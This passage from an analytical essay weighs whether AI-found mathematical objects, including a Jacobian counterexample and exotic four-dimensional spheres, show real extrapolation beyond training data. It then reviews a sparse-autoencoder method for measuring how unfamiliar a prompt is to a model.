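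An internal OpenAI model constructed the third kind of object, exotic four-dimensional spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, so their existence disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model proved the main result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

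Copying cannot explain these results, because if nobody knew the objects, no training corpus contained them as solutions to these problems. That makes these discoveries better evidence of new instances than a score on any public benchmark, where contamination is a concern. Blind search is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the Jacobian counterexample. The system must have used something it had learned to narrow down the possibilities, and that knowledge remained useful where experts had found no answer.

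This may not be extrapolation to a new region, because all three objects have close relatives in the literature. Textbooks and papers contain many polynomial maps with a constant Jacobian determinant. Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces decades ago, and John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. A model trained on this literature could have combined known techniques in a new way. That would still be a major achievement, but it would be closer to producing a missing combination than to reaching a missing region.

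Whether the Jacobian counterexample lies outside the training region depends on how one groups the data. The training data surely contained many polynomial maps in three variables, but none that violate the Jacobian conjecture. Treating maps that violate the conjecture as a separate group would put the counterexample in a new region, but the same method would put every first counterexample to any conjecture in a new region, however similar it was to known examples. For a partition to be useful, someone would have to fix it before the discovery and check the corpus against it, and nobody has done either for these three results.

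The proofs make the problem harder because researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two proofs. Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample by computing a determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. For the operator and the spheres, much of the achievement is proving that they have the required properties, so the object may be a variation on a known construction while the argument is new, or the reverse.

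A single success also does not show how much of the work the network did. The network may have found the idea on its first attempt, or a larger system built around it may have discarded thousands of failed attempts. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know the number of attempts, the tools and human guidance involved, and the problems on which the same system failed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from inside the model

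When the training corpus is unavailable, a model's internal activity might give indirect evidence of what is unfamiliar to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026) looks for this evidence with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often interpret these features as concepts, such as a topic or a writing style.

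The researchers found that unfamiliar prompts activated more concepts unrelated to the input. They used this to measure how unfamiliar a prompt is to a model, then used the measure to fine-tune models to handle unfamiliar prompts better. The method could help detect unreliable answers before a model writes them.

The method has two weaknesses as a test of extrapolation. First, some of the unfamiliar prompts contained small typing errors, which can look unusual to a model without requiring any new structure in the answer. Second, the method measures how unfamiliar the input is, but a discovery is new in its output. A question about the Jacobian conjecture is familiar to a model trained on mathematics, so a low unfamiliarity score for the question would not show that the counterexample was familiar too.

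Researchers could calibrate such a measure on small models whose training data they know completely. In the program-writing experiment, for example, they could record the model's internal activity while it writes correct programs from both sides of the syntactic boundary. If the measure separated the two groups when they were matched for length and difficulty, it would be more credible as a guide to commercial models. It would still need a separate test on those models, because activity that is unusual in a small network may be normal in a large one.
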